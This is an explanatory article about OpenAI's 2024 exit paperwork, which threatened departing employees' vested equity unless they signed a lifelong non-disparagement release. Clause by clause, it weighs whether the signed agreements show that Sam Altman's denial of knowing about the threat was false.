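# Sam Altman's denial that he knew of OpenAI's threat to departing employees' vested equity

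## What did departing OpenAI employees have to sign, and what could they lose?

In May 2024 Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to disparage the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day and wrote that he "did not know this was happening". Four days later Vox published internal documents, including an agreement signed by Altman that let the company cancel that equity.

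The first report came at the end of a busy week for OpenAI. On Monday 13 May, the company had launched a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation. Then Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, resigned, and so did Jan Leike. The two had led the "superalignment" team, which worked on the risks of very powerful AI. Sutskever left with a friendly message, while Leike at first wrote only "I resigned." Outsiders wanted to know what had happened, but hardly anyone who had worked at the company would talk.

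In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published on Friday 17 May, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) described an exit agreement that could explain former employees' silence. It barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Anyone who declined to sign it, or who signed and broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which for many was worth millions of dollars. OpenAI replied after publication that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if someone did not sign a release. Sources close to the company told Piper they understood this to be a change of policy. Asked whether the policy had changed, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

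Piper did not report whether Sutskever or Leike had signed anything, and Leike publicly criticised the company's attitude to safety that same Friday. The agreement explains the silence of former staff in general better than it explains the conduct of those two.

### Vested units, and why they are hard to sell

As Business Insider explained in its coverage of the affair, technology companies pay employees partly in equity, a stake in the business, and employees accept lower starting salaries in the hope that the stake will one day be worth a great deal. Employees earn the equity they are granted by staying at the company, and it "vests" in instalments on dates set in the contract. Someone who leaves early forfeits the unvested remainder, which is normal. Employees regard vested equity as theirs, much like salary already in the bank, and taking it back is called a clawback.

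OpenAI staff received equity in the form of what Sherwood News calls profit participation units, rather than ordinary stock. *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, by Victor and Woo, described these as essentially rights to future profits. Employees held them through a separate company, Aestas, and OpenAI called them "Units" in its own papers.

OpenAI employees in 2024 could not sell their vested units on a stock market, as Google employees can with vested shares. The company had no listing in prospect and was too expensive for anyone to acquire, so employees could get money for their units in the near term only through a sale that OpenAI arranged, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024). In such a sale, called a tender offer, outside investors buy from employees at a set price during a set period. OpenAI had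 held three tender offers, one in mid-2021, one in the spring of 2023, and one between November 2023 and March 2024. The last valued the company at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024).

Former employees already sold their equity on worse terms than current employees. CNBC found that they typically sold months later, and in at least two of the rounds they could sell no more than $2 million each, compared with $10 million for current employees. Those who had gone to a competitor sold through separate private transactions. OpenAI said it kept these sales separate because the law required it to give every buyer and seller in one offer the same information, some of it commercially sensitive. Fortune (2024) described the earlier rounds as having penalised people who joined competitors.

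The sums grew later. In October 2025 more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of equity in one round, an average of close to $11 million each, and about 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million per person, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. A former OpenAI researcher named Ho told Fortune (2026) of "stressing about" locked-up vested equity that made up a "huge proportion of my net worth".

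OpenAI threatened former employees with two kinds of financial harm. It could cancel their equity units, or it could let them keep the units but exclude them from every sale.

### The separation letter

The papers that OpenAI (2024) gave to people who resigned that year began with a letter, mostly about routine matters such as returning the laptop, filing expenses and when health insurance would end. One sentence concerned vested units. To keep them, OpenAI told the employee, "you are required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days". OpenAI cited section 4 of the employee's grant agreements, the contracts under which it had issued the units, and said that it would provide the release.

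An employee who knew how such departures usually go would find nothing alarming in that sentence. In a general release, a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer, commonly in exchange for some extra pay. The promise to stay silent appeared in the second document, headed "General Release", and the letter did not mention it.

### The General Release, clause by clause

Under paragraph 6 of the release, the employee gives up almost every kind of claim arising from the job, including claims about discrimination, retaliation, unpaid bonuses and whistleblowing, except those the law does not allow anyone to waive. Under paragraph 5, the employee may still file charges with a government agency and give it information, but may not collect any money as a result.

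In return, OpenAI agreed in paragraph 1 only that the employee "will retain all equity Units, if any, vested as of the Termination Date", which the employee had already earned. OpenAI offered no severance pay or additional equity, and in paragraph 2 the employee agreed that nothing more was due. Piper later wrote that when she read this term, she knew the company had crossed a line that many in the industry hold close to sacred.

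Paragraph 10 requires the employee to keep the agreement's terms and the settlement amount confidential "now and forever." The employee may tell only a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family, and is liable for the breach if any of them repeats the information. Exceptions cover disclosures required by law, information about sexual harassment (unless the employee is the accused), and rights under the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal statute on workers' collective rights. Piper reported that merely acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. This version is slightly narrower because it protects only the terms and the amount, but a former employee would have had trouble explaining a refusal to comment without hinting at both.

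Paragraph 12 contains a separate duty covering trade secrets and other confidential business information. Such duties are routine, and OpenAI's staff had already accepted one when they joined.

Under the non-disparagement clause in paragraph 14, the employee agrees not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party. Defamation law already covers damaging falsehoods, but this clause goes further because a true statement can be disparaging and derogatory, and the clause has no exception for truth. It also bars the employee from disparaging OpenAI's officers, directors, employees, investors and lawyers. It has no end date, which is why Piper could call it lifelong.

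The non-disparagement clause applies to statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", so a dry technical disagreement at a conference might well fall outside it. It exempts rights under the labour statute that an employee cannot sign away. It also allows compliance with the law and with valid orders from courts and agencies, although the employee must promptly notify OpenAI's human resources department of any such order. Together with paragraph 5, these exceptions allow a former employee to report OpenAI to a regulator, but telling a newspaper the same thing could breach the clause.

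Under paragraph 11, if OpenAI "establishes a breach", it can recover its legal fees and what the employee received under the agreement, expressly including equity. It can also claim damages and ask for an order to stop the conduct. The paragraph mentions "non-competition" obligations set forth in the agreement, but none of the release's paragraphs forbids working for a competitor. This mismatch and two paragraphs marked as intentionally blank make the release look like a template that nobody had tidied up. Under paragraph 20, an arbitrator in San Francisco decides disputes, with no judge or jury, and the losing side pays the winner's lawyers.

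Last comes the deadline. Under paragraph 24 the agreement is void unless the employee signs it within seven days.

### A hypothetical employee with $2 million

Suppose, purely as a hypothetical, that an engineer resigns in early 2024 holding vested units worth $2 million at the latest tender price.

If she signs, she keeps the units and can hope to sell them in the next tender offer. Former employees can sell up to $2 million in each offer, so one could be enough to sell them all. In return, she gives up any claims she had against OpenAI. She also can't publicly disparage the company or its executives, or explain why she can't.

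If she refuses to sign, she can say anything that isn't confidential and keeps her right to sue. But under the separation letter, she loses the $2 million after 60 days.

Suppose she signs and, two years later, publishes an entirely accurate essay arguing that OpenAI's managers ignored safety warnings. OpenAI would have to persuade an arbitrator that the essay was disparaging and reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. If it succeeded, she would owe it the units, its legal costs and possibly damages. She would also have given up her own claims when she signed, so she would be worse off than if she had refused. Paragraph 11 doesn't make clear whether OpenAI could demand the proceeds if she had already sold the units.

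### Sixty days on paper, seven in practice

Under the letter, the engineer has 60 days to sign a release, but OpenAI supplies the release and its offer expires after seven days. After that, she has nothing to sign for the rest of the 60 days unless OpenAI chooses to send her another copy. The documents don't specify when the seven days begin.

OpenAI's staff held people to the shorter limit. In two cases Piper reviewed for her second Vox report, published on 22 May, the termination documents expired after a week. One of the employees asked for another week, and a company representative replied by email that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another employee asked for two more weeks and was told that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". The representative added that this was true for everyone and that the company was "just doing things by the book".

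A week is little time to find an employment lawyer, especially one who understands profit units in a private holding company. Yet paragraph 9 required signers to declare that they were acting voluntarily and without duress, and that they had either used their own lawyer or chosen not to. According to Piper, most former employees gave in.

One departing employee declined to sign the first version of the agreement and took legal advice. OpenAI then threatened to make his units unsaleable instead of cancelling them. It wrote in later documents that without a signed release, "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in any other opportunity to sell that the company arranged. He called the methods OpenAI used during his departure a "legal retaliation toolbox".

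The new threat was more useful to OpenAI in one respect, because the company could bar a former employee from every sale and still truthfully say that it had never clawed back anyone's vested equity.

CNBC also saw this threat, in the same wording, in exit documents, and saw a condition that participants in a tender comply with all company policies "as determined by OpenAI". When Piper asked whether the company had used the tactic or planned to, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked. The spokesperson did not say what happened to people who had not signed. In June the company told CNBC more directly that eligible former employees had been offered the same price regardless of "what they signed at departure". Neither statement covers how much a person could sell, and those limits had differed fivefold. Piper could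 not establish who had authorised the warning. If OpenAI's account is right, its staff were threatening a penalty that the company had never imposed, but an employee with a week to decide had no way to know that.

### Daniel Kokotajlo refuses

The best-known refusal to sign the exit papers was Daniel Kokotajlo's, which came before any of this was public. He had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. He came to believe that the company was moving too fast, and in 2023 he told Altman that it should put more of its effort into safety. Kokotajlo later said that Altman seemed to agree but that little changed. He resigned in April 2024, writing to his team that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly.

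Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York Times, in an interview republished by the NZ Herald, that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million and that he had been prepared to forfeit all of it. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) gives about $2 million. His own figure is the better one to use, though he was unsure how to value the units at all.

Kokotajlo had discussed the equity earlier on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI risk. After a user called simeon_c suggested that funders of AI safety work compensate him, he replied that the equity was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. When another user asked him to clarify the percentage, he said the family had $15 left for every $85 of equity. With the equity at $1.7 million, that implies they had about $300,000 left. He added that they were doing fine and that nobody should worry.

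He did not sign because he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, though he did not yet know what he would say. This spared him the additional promise not to disparage it, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still limited what he could say. OpenAI later said that it had never taken vested equity, even from people who did not sign. If so, he did not lose his units, though he assumed he would when he made his decision.

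### What lawyers made of the terms

Piper consulted four experts in employment and labour law. The one she quoted, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, called it "egregious and unusual" for a company to threaten to claw back vested equity. Piper also reported that non-disclosure agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but that it is unusual to make vested equity depend on one.

Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, sounded less concerned when CNBC asked him in June. He said OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" but was far from alone in how it handled resales of private securities. Benton-Hayes was discussing the cancellation of equity, while Brayley was discussing control over who may sell it, where private companies generally have wide discretion. Together, their comments suggest that the threat in the separation letter was abnormal and that the threat that replaced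 it was harsh but closer to ordinary practice. Two other lawyers, whom CNBC did not name, saw possible legal problems in the treatment of people who had left for competitors.

Whether a court would have enforced the release is less certain. One possible challenge comes from labour law. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that applies the labour statute, ruled that an employer breaks the law just by offering employees a severance agreement with overbroad secrecy and non-disparagement terms, whether or not anyone signs it (Thompson Coburn, 2026). The clause in that case, like OpenAI's, had no end date. But OpenAI's clause made an exception for rights under the statute, which gave the company at least an argument that it was lawful. The ruling also doesn't cover supervisors, and the statute protects employees who act together over pay and working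 conditions, which may not include publicly warning that a former employer is careless with dangerous technology. The Board followed the same approach in a decision of 7 April 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), although Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026) warned that a new Republican majority could overturn the ruling.

Employees could also object under contract law. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and under paragraph 1 OpenAI gave people only what they had already earned. OpenAI could answer that they had accepted the condition years before, in section 4 of their grant agreements, so the units had never been unconditionally theirs. The employee's best reply would be that the letter described this condition as a release of claims, and that OpenAI added a lifelong promise not to disparage when the employee left. One LessWrong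 commenter, a layman, guessed that taking vested equity from people who refused to sign "sounds likely to not hold up in court", and proposed paying for a lawsuit to find out.

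## What did Altman say, and what had OpenAI's leaders signed?

On Saturday 18 May 2024, the day after the first Vox report appeared, Altman responded with a short post on X. He made five claims, four about what OpenAI had done or would do and one about what he had known.

Altman began by saying, "we have never clawed back anyone's vested equity". Piper had reported threats to cancel units but no case in which OpenAI had carried one out, so nothing she had published contradicted him.

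Altman then promised that OpenAI would not take vested equity "if people do not sign a separation agreement", or if they declined to agree to non-disparagement. Read strictly, this protects people who refuse to sign, but not those who signed and later criticised the company, whose units the General Release allowed OpenAI to recover. Altman added that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", which sounds as if it covers everybody. He did not mention the other threat, exclusion from tender offers.

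Third, Altman admitted that "there was a provision about potential equity cancellation in our previous exit docs" and wrote that it should never have been "in any documents or communication". The word "previous" made the papers sound older than they were, since OpenAI's staff had been pressing people to sign such papers that same spring. Altman also mentioned only the exit papers, although the rule behind the provision was in the agreement that governed the units. Fortune (2024) treated the post as confirmation of what former employees had been saying.

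The fourth claim is the disputed one. Altman called the episode one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed running openai" and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He did not say what "this" meant. Piper took him to mean that he had not known OpenAI "had provisions that threatened equity".

Last, he wrote that the team had already been fixing the standard exit paperwork "over the past month or so". He said OpenAI would also fix the old agreement of any former employee who was worried about it and contacted him, so in practice former employees had to ask him personally for permission to criticise him.

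When IT Brew (2024) asked OpenAI for comment, spokesperson Tanya Takahashi replied that Altman's post was the extent of the company's statement, so for a few days his personal post was also OpenAI's official version of events.

### Kwon's message to staff

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, acknowledged in a message to employees that was leaked to Vox that the provision had been in place since 2019. "The team did catch this ~month ago", he wrote, and the fact that it had taken so long "is on me". That agrees with Altman's timing and puts the discovery around the middle of April 2024, before any press coverage. On Kwon's account, OpenAI had the provision for about five years before anyone in charge noticed a problem.

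OpenAI's documents give the 2019 date some support. In paragraph 2 of OpenAI's 2024 release, unvested equity expires under "limited partnership agreements", although the holding company was no longer a limited partnership by then. The wording evidently came from an earlier arrangement.

Piper once suggested an even earlier start. In *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*, she told the writer and podcaster Patrick McKenzie about people who had signed seven years before, when OpenAI was "a tiny nonprofit". Kwon's date is safer for the equity threat, because a nonprofit has no owners and therefore no equity to cancel.

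Jacob Hilton, a former employee, confirmed that the threat was in use well before 2024. In a thread quoted by Fortune, he wrote that when he left a little over a year earlier, he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". He therefore left in roughly the first half of 2023, close to the date on the agreement that Altman signed.

### Who signed which paper

Vox published the documents on 22 May. Four executives had signed different papers for different companies in the OpenAI group. OpenAI OpCo was the employer, and a sister company, OpenAI GP, managed Aestas, the holding company for employees' units.

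| Document | Signatory | On behalf of |
|---|---|---|
| Separation letter, 2024 | Diane Yoon, vice-president of people | OpenAI OpCo |
| Separation letter, 2024 | Jason Kwon, general counsel at the time | OpenAI GP |
| General Release, 2024 | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer, according to Vox | OpenAI OpCo |
| Aestas agreement, 10 April 2023 | Sam Altman, chief executive | OpenAI GP, for itself and for the members |

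The redacted copy of the release has "Bradford Lightcap" printed in the signature block but no visible signature, so it does not by itself prove that he signed. Piper, who had hundreds of pages of leaked documents, reported that he did, and there is no particular reason to doubt her.

Kwon's message to staff, in which he apologised for not catching the sentence, is hard to reconcile with his signature on the letter. The sentence told departing employees that they had to sign a release to keep their vested units, and it is in plain English on the first page. He may have signed a stack of form letters without rereading them, but he was the company's chief lawyer.

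Altman's name does not appear in the letter or the release, but some coverage left this unclear. Gizmodo introduced its story with senior executives who "reportedly signed off on restrictive non-disparagement agreements", then wrote that Altman and others had signed documents that "held equity over the heads of former employees". The second statement is defensible because the Aestas agreement did that. But a reader who takes the two together will conclude that Altman signed the agreements silencing individual employees, which the published documents do not show. Business Insider was more careful, writing that he had signed documents for the holding company.

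The phrase "incorporation documents", which Vox used and others copied, is a little misleading. Aestas was a limited liability company, and Altman signed its operating agreement, the contract that sets out what the owners may do and what powers the manager has over them. The words "Amended and Restated" in the title show that it replaced an earlier version. If Kwon's date is right, the cancellation rule was probably older than Altman's 2023 signature.

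### Cancellation for not signing a release

The cover of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) has a notice that the company exists to advance OpenAI's mission of safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence, and that this duty takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit. The terms on losing units are in section 7, about fifty pages in.

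Most of section 7.5 is ordinary. Units vest over four years: none in the first year, a quarter on the first anniversary, and the rest in equal monthly instalments. McKenzie describes the same schedule as very common in the technology industry. An employee with a single grant who leaves after two and a half years has earned the first quarter plus 18 of the 36 monthly instalments, or 62.5% of the grant. OpenAI cancels the other 37.5%.

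Under Section 7.5(c), which covers the 62.5%, a departing member must sign a general release of claims within 60 days. If she doesn't, her units "shall be cancelled and reduced to zero", effective the day she left. Her capital account, the record of her share of the company's value, also goes to zero. If Aestas has paid her anything in the meantime that she wasn't entitled to because of the cancellation, she must promptly return it. The rule applies even if a member dies or becomes permanently incapacitated, and her estate or legal representative then has the same 60 days to sign.

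The word "shall" in 7.5(c) makes the cancellation automatic once OpenAI determines that it did not receive a proper release. OpenAI has said that it never took vested units from people who did not sign. If so, it did not apply its own mandatory rule when people missed the deadline.

In the separation letter, which Kwon and Yoon signed, OpenAI declared the employee a "Withdrawn Member" and the end of the job a "Withdrawal Event". These are defined terms in the Aestas agreement, which Altman signed. Under that agreement, a Withdrawal Event starts the 60-day period, and the agreement also sets the penalty. Many employees held their units through a second company, Aestas Management Company, but section 7.5 applies on a "Look Through Basis", so it covers them too.

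### A release of claims, in a form OpenAI accepts

Clause 7.5(c) requires a release of legal claims against Aestas and its members for everything up to the date of departure. It does not require silence or mention criticism of the company, but someone who read only this clause would still learn that OpenAI could cancel vested units.

A later sentence requires each release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which could let OpenAI include the lifelong promise not to disparage it. OpenAI wrote three limits on that power, but none covered the freedom to criticise the company. It could not make the departing member give up her right to indemnification (having the company cover certain legal costs and liabilities), payments it had withheld through gross negligence or wilful misconduct, or claims about anything that happened after she left.

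The more natural reading is that OpenAI could judge only how the member gave up her claims, so she could have kept her units by offering a plain waiver within 60 days. OpenAI could argue that she had agreed to let it decide what was acceptable, and that it could therefore require a promise of silence, but that reading would have let it ask for practically anything.

### Cancellation after a removal

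Section 7.5(d) gives OpenAI a separate power to cancel vested equity, which Vox described too broadly. Piper paraphrased it as letting the company cut vested equity to zero, at its sole discretion, for "any employee who is terminated by the company." The clause does grant that discretion, but only for some removals from membership of Aestas, and removal from membership is not the same as losing a job.

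Under section 7.3(b), OpenAI may force a member out of Aestas because the person no longer works for the group. This ground fits an ordinary dismissal, and it does not trigger cancellation under section 7.5(d). Removal for misusing confidential information, or because the person's membership creates legal or regulatory trouble, does not trigger cancellation either.

The removals that do trigger cancellation include two on technical grounds that few employees would ever have to worry about. One applies to members who acquired their interest in breach of the transfer rules or gave false assurances on joining, and the other to members with too many people holding an interest through them. The remaining ground is much wider, because it lets OpenAI remove a member for "Cause", or if it determines in good faith that the person's continued full membership would be "materially adverse to the interests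 of the Company" or its affiliates. OpenAI can then backdate the cancellation to the conduct that led to the removal and reclaim payments made since.

Clause 7.5(d) therefore does not cover an employee who is laid off, contrary to what Vox's sentence implies. It could well cover an employee dismissed for misconduct. A former employee who publishes damaging criticism is harder to classify. OpenAI might say that this person's membership had become materially adverse to its interests, but it would have to reach that view in good faith, and the letter had already treated the person as withdrawn for a different reason. Piper's paraphrase is wrong about the clause's scope, but her sources' worry about how OpenAI might use it was reasonable.

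### Forced purchase and control of sales

A former employee who signed the release and kept her units still had a weaker position than before. Under section 7.4 she became an "Assignee", who keeps the economic value of an interest but has no vote and no right to see the company's books. If she suspected that Aestas had underpaid her, she could hire an accounting firm at her own expense at most once a year, but the firm could tell her only whether she had received everything she was due.

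Section 7.8(g) allowed OpenAI to buy her out, or make her sell, at any time and without giving a reason, for cash equal to "Fair Market Value". This is a forced purchase rather than a confiscation, but it could still be expensive for her. The price depends on how OpenAI determines the value, and someone forced to sell her units in a fast-growing company misses any later gains.

Under section 7.9, fully vested units "may be eligible" for sale in tender offers. The manager, OpenAI GP, decides which holders may take part, how many units they may sell, when, and at what price. The clause sets no standard for choosing among holders. Under section 7.2(a), a member also needs the company's consent to transfer units to anyone else, so someone left out of a tender offer would need that consent to sell to a private buyer.

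This is the authority behind OpenAI's second threat, made to the departing employee who had taken legal advice. Altman's post dealt with cancellation, and so with 7.5(c). It did not change OpenAI's powers under 7.8(g) and 7.9. A source close to the company complained to Piper that the documents were meant to put the mission first but "instead they set up multiple ways to retaliate" against departing critics. That is a hostile description of clauses that also have ordinary uses, such as controlling who owns a private company. But nothing in 7.9 would have prevented OpenAI from using it to retaliate.

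### Three signatures, all Altman's

Piper read the agreement because OpenAI had cited it as the source of its authority over vested units. She scrolled to the last page to find out who had set up the arrangement and found three signatures, all Altman's.

Altman signed the agreement three times, each time as chief executive of OpenAI GP. OpenAI GP signed once for itself, as the manager of Aestas. It signed the other two times as "attorney-in-fact", meaning someone, not necessarily a lawyer, with authority to sign for another person. One of those signatures was for the members listed in a schedule to the agreement, and the other was for the existing members. Companies with many small owners often do this because collecting hundreds of signatures for every contract amendment would be slow.

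It is still odd that Altman signed both for the company that could cancel the units and for the people whose units it could cancel. The members did not have to sign this version themselves to be bound by it. The three signatures are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they are three blocks on one page of one agreement, and Altman may have signed them in a single sitting. How much they show about what he knew is a separate question.

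### What OpenAI did not answer

Before publishing, Vox asked OpenAI whether and how the clauses had got into the holding company's documents without Altman's knowledge. The company did not answer directly, but Kwon sent a statement that said "We are sorry for the distress this has caused great people" and that OpenAI had been working to fix the problem as quickly as possible. He did not say who had drafted or reviewed the clauses, or whether anyone had explained them to Altman before he signed.

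Vox also asked whether Altman's public statement that he had not known about the language contradicted his signature on an agreement that contained it. OpenAI did not respond to that question.

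## Do the documents show that Altman's denial was false?

Altman wrote that he "did not know this was happening". Whether the published documents show this to be false depends largely on what he meant by "this". He could have meant that he did not know OpenAI had any clause for cancelling vested units. He could have meant that he knew of such a clause but did not know the company was using it to make departing employees promise silence. Or he could have meant only that he did not know what staff were telling people who hesitated to sign.

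The "this" in Altman's denial naturally refers to the cancellation provision in the exit papers, which he mentions in the sentence just before. But people don't usually say that a clause is "happening". The word better suits a practice, such as putting the clause in front of everyone who resigns. Piper takes Altman to mean that he knew of no such provision at all, which is the broadest version of the denial and the easiest to refute. A narrower version is at least as faithful to the text, because Altman was apologising for the exit papers, which other people had signed.

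### How much the signed agreement proves

The Aestas agreement is strong evidence against the broad denial, because it contains the cancellation clause and Altman signed it. If he meant in May 2024 that he did not know OpenAI had such a clause anywhere, then he had not read or understood the clause when he signed the agreement thirteen months earlier, had forgotten it, or was not telling the truth.

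The agreement is much weaker evidence that Altman knew OpenAI was using the clause to silence people, because the clause does not mention criticism. To learn of the promise of silence, he would have had to see the General Release, which OpenAI issued in Lightcap's name, or hear about it from someone who had.

Altman's signature on the April 2023 agreement is almost no evidence that he knew about the threats OpenAI representatives emailed in the spring of 2024. The rank of Kwon and Lightcap, who signed the exit papers, is better evidence, because it would be a little surprising if neither had ever mentioned the subject to him. Still, none of the documents that Vox published is a message to or from Altman about people leaving.

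### From signature to knowledge

People who think Altman's signature on the agreement proves his denial false are making a series of inferences, each based on the one before: that he read the agreement, understood it, still remembered it a year later, and therefore knew what OpenAI was doing with it.

The signature itself is solid, and Kwon did not dispute it in his statement to Vox.

Whether he read it is much less certain. A person who signs a contract is generally bound by it, read or unread, but that rule is not evidence of what the signer knew. Courts need it because people so often sign things they haven't read. The terms on losing units came about fifty pages into a long agreement. Altman was signing it on behalf of a company, and executives doing that commonly rely on a lawyer's summary. A summary of an amended agreement would probably focus on the changes, and the cancellation rule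 was not one of them if Kwon was right that the provision went back to 2019.

If Altman read the clause, he almost certainly understood that OpenAI could cancel vested units, because the words "cancelled and reduced to zero" are hard to misread. He might have seen little wrong with asking for a release, and thought only that OpenAI did not want lawsuits from people it had made rich. But the same clause contains the unusual part, a penalty on pay that people had already earned.

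Altman could also have read the clause in 2023 and forgotten it by the time he posted his denial. Thirteen months passed between the signature and the post, and during that time OpenAI's board fired him and took him back within five days. If he had forgotten the clause, his denial would be false, but he would not have been lying.

The weakest step is from knowing about the clause to knowing how OpenAI used it, because Altman's signature is no evidence for that step. For illustration, if a reader thinks it 70% likely that Altman read the clause, 90% likely that he understood it if he read it, and 70% likely that he remembered it if he understood it, the chance that he had it in mind when he wrote the post is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 44%. If the reader also thinks it 40% likely that someone who remembered the clause knew OpenAI was using it to obtain silence, the chance that Altman both remembered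 the clause and knew of this use is about 18%. A reader who trusts Altman less can choose higher numbers, but needs evidence other than the signature to justify the last one.

However, the calculation covers only the possibility that Altman learned about the practice by reading the agreement. He could also have learned about it from a lawyer or a departing colleague.

### Reasons to think he knew anyway

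The best argument against Altman is that equity was so important to employees that a chief executive competing for scarce researchers would normally know the terms on which they held it. Piper reported that OpenAI employees often expected to receive most of their total pay as equity, so the cancellation clause gave the company power over most of what many of them had earned.

Altman also had a recent reason to think about employees' units. When the board fired him in November 2023, the investment firm Thrive was about to lead a purchase of employees' units at the $86 billion valuation. Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if he came back. But Altman could have followed the tender offer closely, including its price and date, without knowing what happened to employees who resigned and wouldn't sign a release.

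The fact that Altman signed three times adds little to the case that his denial was false. Two of the signatures are more awkward for him because he gave them on behalf of the members, and someone signing for others has a particular reason to find out what he is agreeing to. This is a good argument that he should have read the clause, but a weaker argument that he did.

In Altman's favor, even people with a lot of their own money at stake missed the arrangement. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who held equity in the company and later accused Altman of lying about the arrangement, learned of it only in 2024, according to Futurism. His ignorance is easier to excuse than Altman's would be, because employees did not have to sign the Aestas agreement personally, but it shows that the terms were not common knowledge inside the company.

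Other accusations against Altman give little help in judging this denial. Piper noted in her second report that the board had fired him for being "not consistently candid", but the board did not mention exit papers. An episode from 2019 is more relevant because it also concerns a contract. According to Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team and later co-founded the rival company Anthropic, he confronted Altman about a clause that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. Altman denied that the clause existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he does not remember this. Even if Amodei is right in every detail, Altman may have known about the clause and denied it, or he may equally have not known what was in his own company's contract.

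### The month before the apology

The timing of the apology raises a separate difficulty from the signature. According to Kwon's and Altman's accounts, someone at OpenAI knew about the problem by about mid-April 2024, but neither man said when Altman found out.

If his colleagues told Altman about the provision in April, he knew about it for some weeks before Vox's first report, and his denial can be true only of the period before they told him. OpenAI had not yet told former employees that their equity was safe. Piper dated the emails pressing people to sign only to that spring, so OpenAI's representatives may have sent them before or after the team noticed the problem. If they sent some after Altman learned of the provision, the threats continued for a short time while he knew about it. If he first heard of the problem from Vox, his denial could be true of the whole period before the report,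 but his staff had then spent a month rewriting the terms on which people kept their equity, and had not told him.

### "And I should have"

Altman added that he should have known. He was still denying that he knew, though readers can easily take the remark for a partial confession. The law similarly distinguishes actual knowledge from constructive knowledge, which means treating people as if they knew what they would have learned by taking reasonable care.

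The documents leave very little doubt that Altman had constructive knowledge of the penalty, meaning that he should have known about it. He ran the company, his signature was on the contract that contained the penalty, and two of his senior executives signed the papers that applied it. He can be held responsible for the policy without proof that he lied, and he accepted that responsibility when he wrote "this is on me".

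### "We have never clawed back"

The post's other factual claim, that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, is better supported. Nobody has documented a cancellation, and the absence of complaints is some evidence that none happened, although OpenAI had for years made departing employees promise silence to keep their equity. Anyone who lost units for refusing to sign would not have been bound by those promises, and the money lost would have been a strong reason to come forward after two Vox reports. The absence of complaints is weaker evidence about people who signed, criticised the company and then lost their units, because the release would have sent them to private arbitration and forbidden them to discuss the release's terms.

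Some LessWrong commenters wondered whether "vested equity" was a lawyerly phrase that excluded the profit participation units OpenAI actually issued. One replied that the phrase had to include the units because, as far as the commenter knew, employees had no other kind of equity. That seems right, since OpenAI's separation letter used the term "vested Units", and Altman's promise would have applied to nothing if it excluded them.

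Piper's better objection was that OpenAI could make people's equity depend on a signature, without clawing anything back, by threatening to shut them out of tender offers. That was nearly true for someone who needed money in 2024. But exclusion is less severe than cancellation, because the holder keeps a claim on future profits and can hope for a stock-market listing, which OpenAI was reportedly preparing by the spring of 2026. Piper could not establish that OpenAI had ever excluded anyone, so on the available evidence both penalties remained threats.

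So Altman's sentence is probably true but not very reassuring. OpenAI did not need to cancel the units of someone like Hilton, who had signed to keep them, because the threat had already worked. If most people gave in, as Piper reported, a record of no cancellations is roughly what an effective threat would produce.

### What people concluded

The first journalists to write about the documents differed considerably in how much they concluded from the same signature. Piper wrote cautiously that the papers "complicate" the executives' claim of ignorance, and that it was "hard to understand how the executive team could have signed" them without realising what was going on. Her argument is stronger against the team as a whole than against any one member, because the published papers do not show anyone signing both the separation letter and the Aestas agreement.

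Business Insider reported that the new Vox story "questions" Altman's statement. Gizmodo went further, saying that the documents "suggest Altman did know". Gizmodo's claim is reasonable about the clause in the Aestas agreement, but too strong about the promise of silence or the pressure from staff.

One LessWrong commenter at first doubted that OpenAI could take back vested equity, but after reading Piper's second report decided that "the denial was a verifiably false statement". The commenter had checked the terms of equity from past and current employers and found nothing similar, which is decent evidence that OpenAI's terms were unusual. But Altman had already admitted that the provision existed. He denied knowing about it, and nobody can tell from the text of a contract whether he did.

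### Markov's declaration

The most direct accusation came almost a year later, in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and others of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. On 11 April 2025 the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked a federal court in California to hear from twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, Hilton and Markov. In his three-page declaration, quoted in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025), Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about how much he had known of the lifetime non-disparagement agreements and how involved he was in them.

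Markov was describing an all-hands meeting about the exit terms. In Futurism's retelling, Altman told employees there that he had not known the clause existed, and Vox published the agreement with Altman's signature immediately afterwards. If that is accurate, Altman made the broad denial in person and can no longer rely on the vagueness of "this" in his post. But his exact words matter, and Futurism is an unreliable source for them. The same article says employees signed the non-disparagement agreements early in their time at OpenAI, when they actually signed them as they left.

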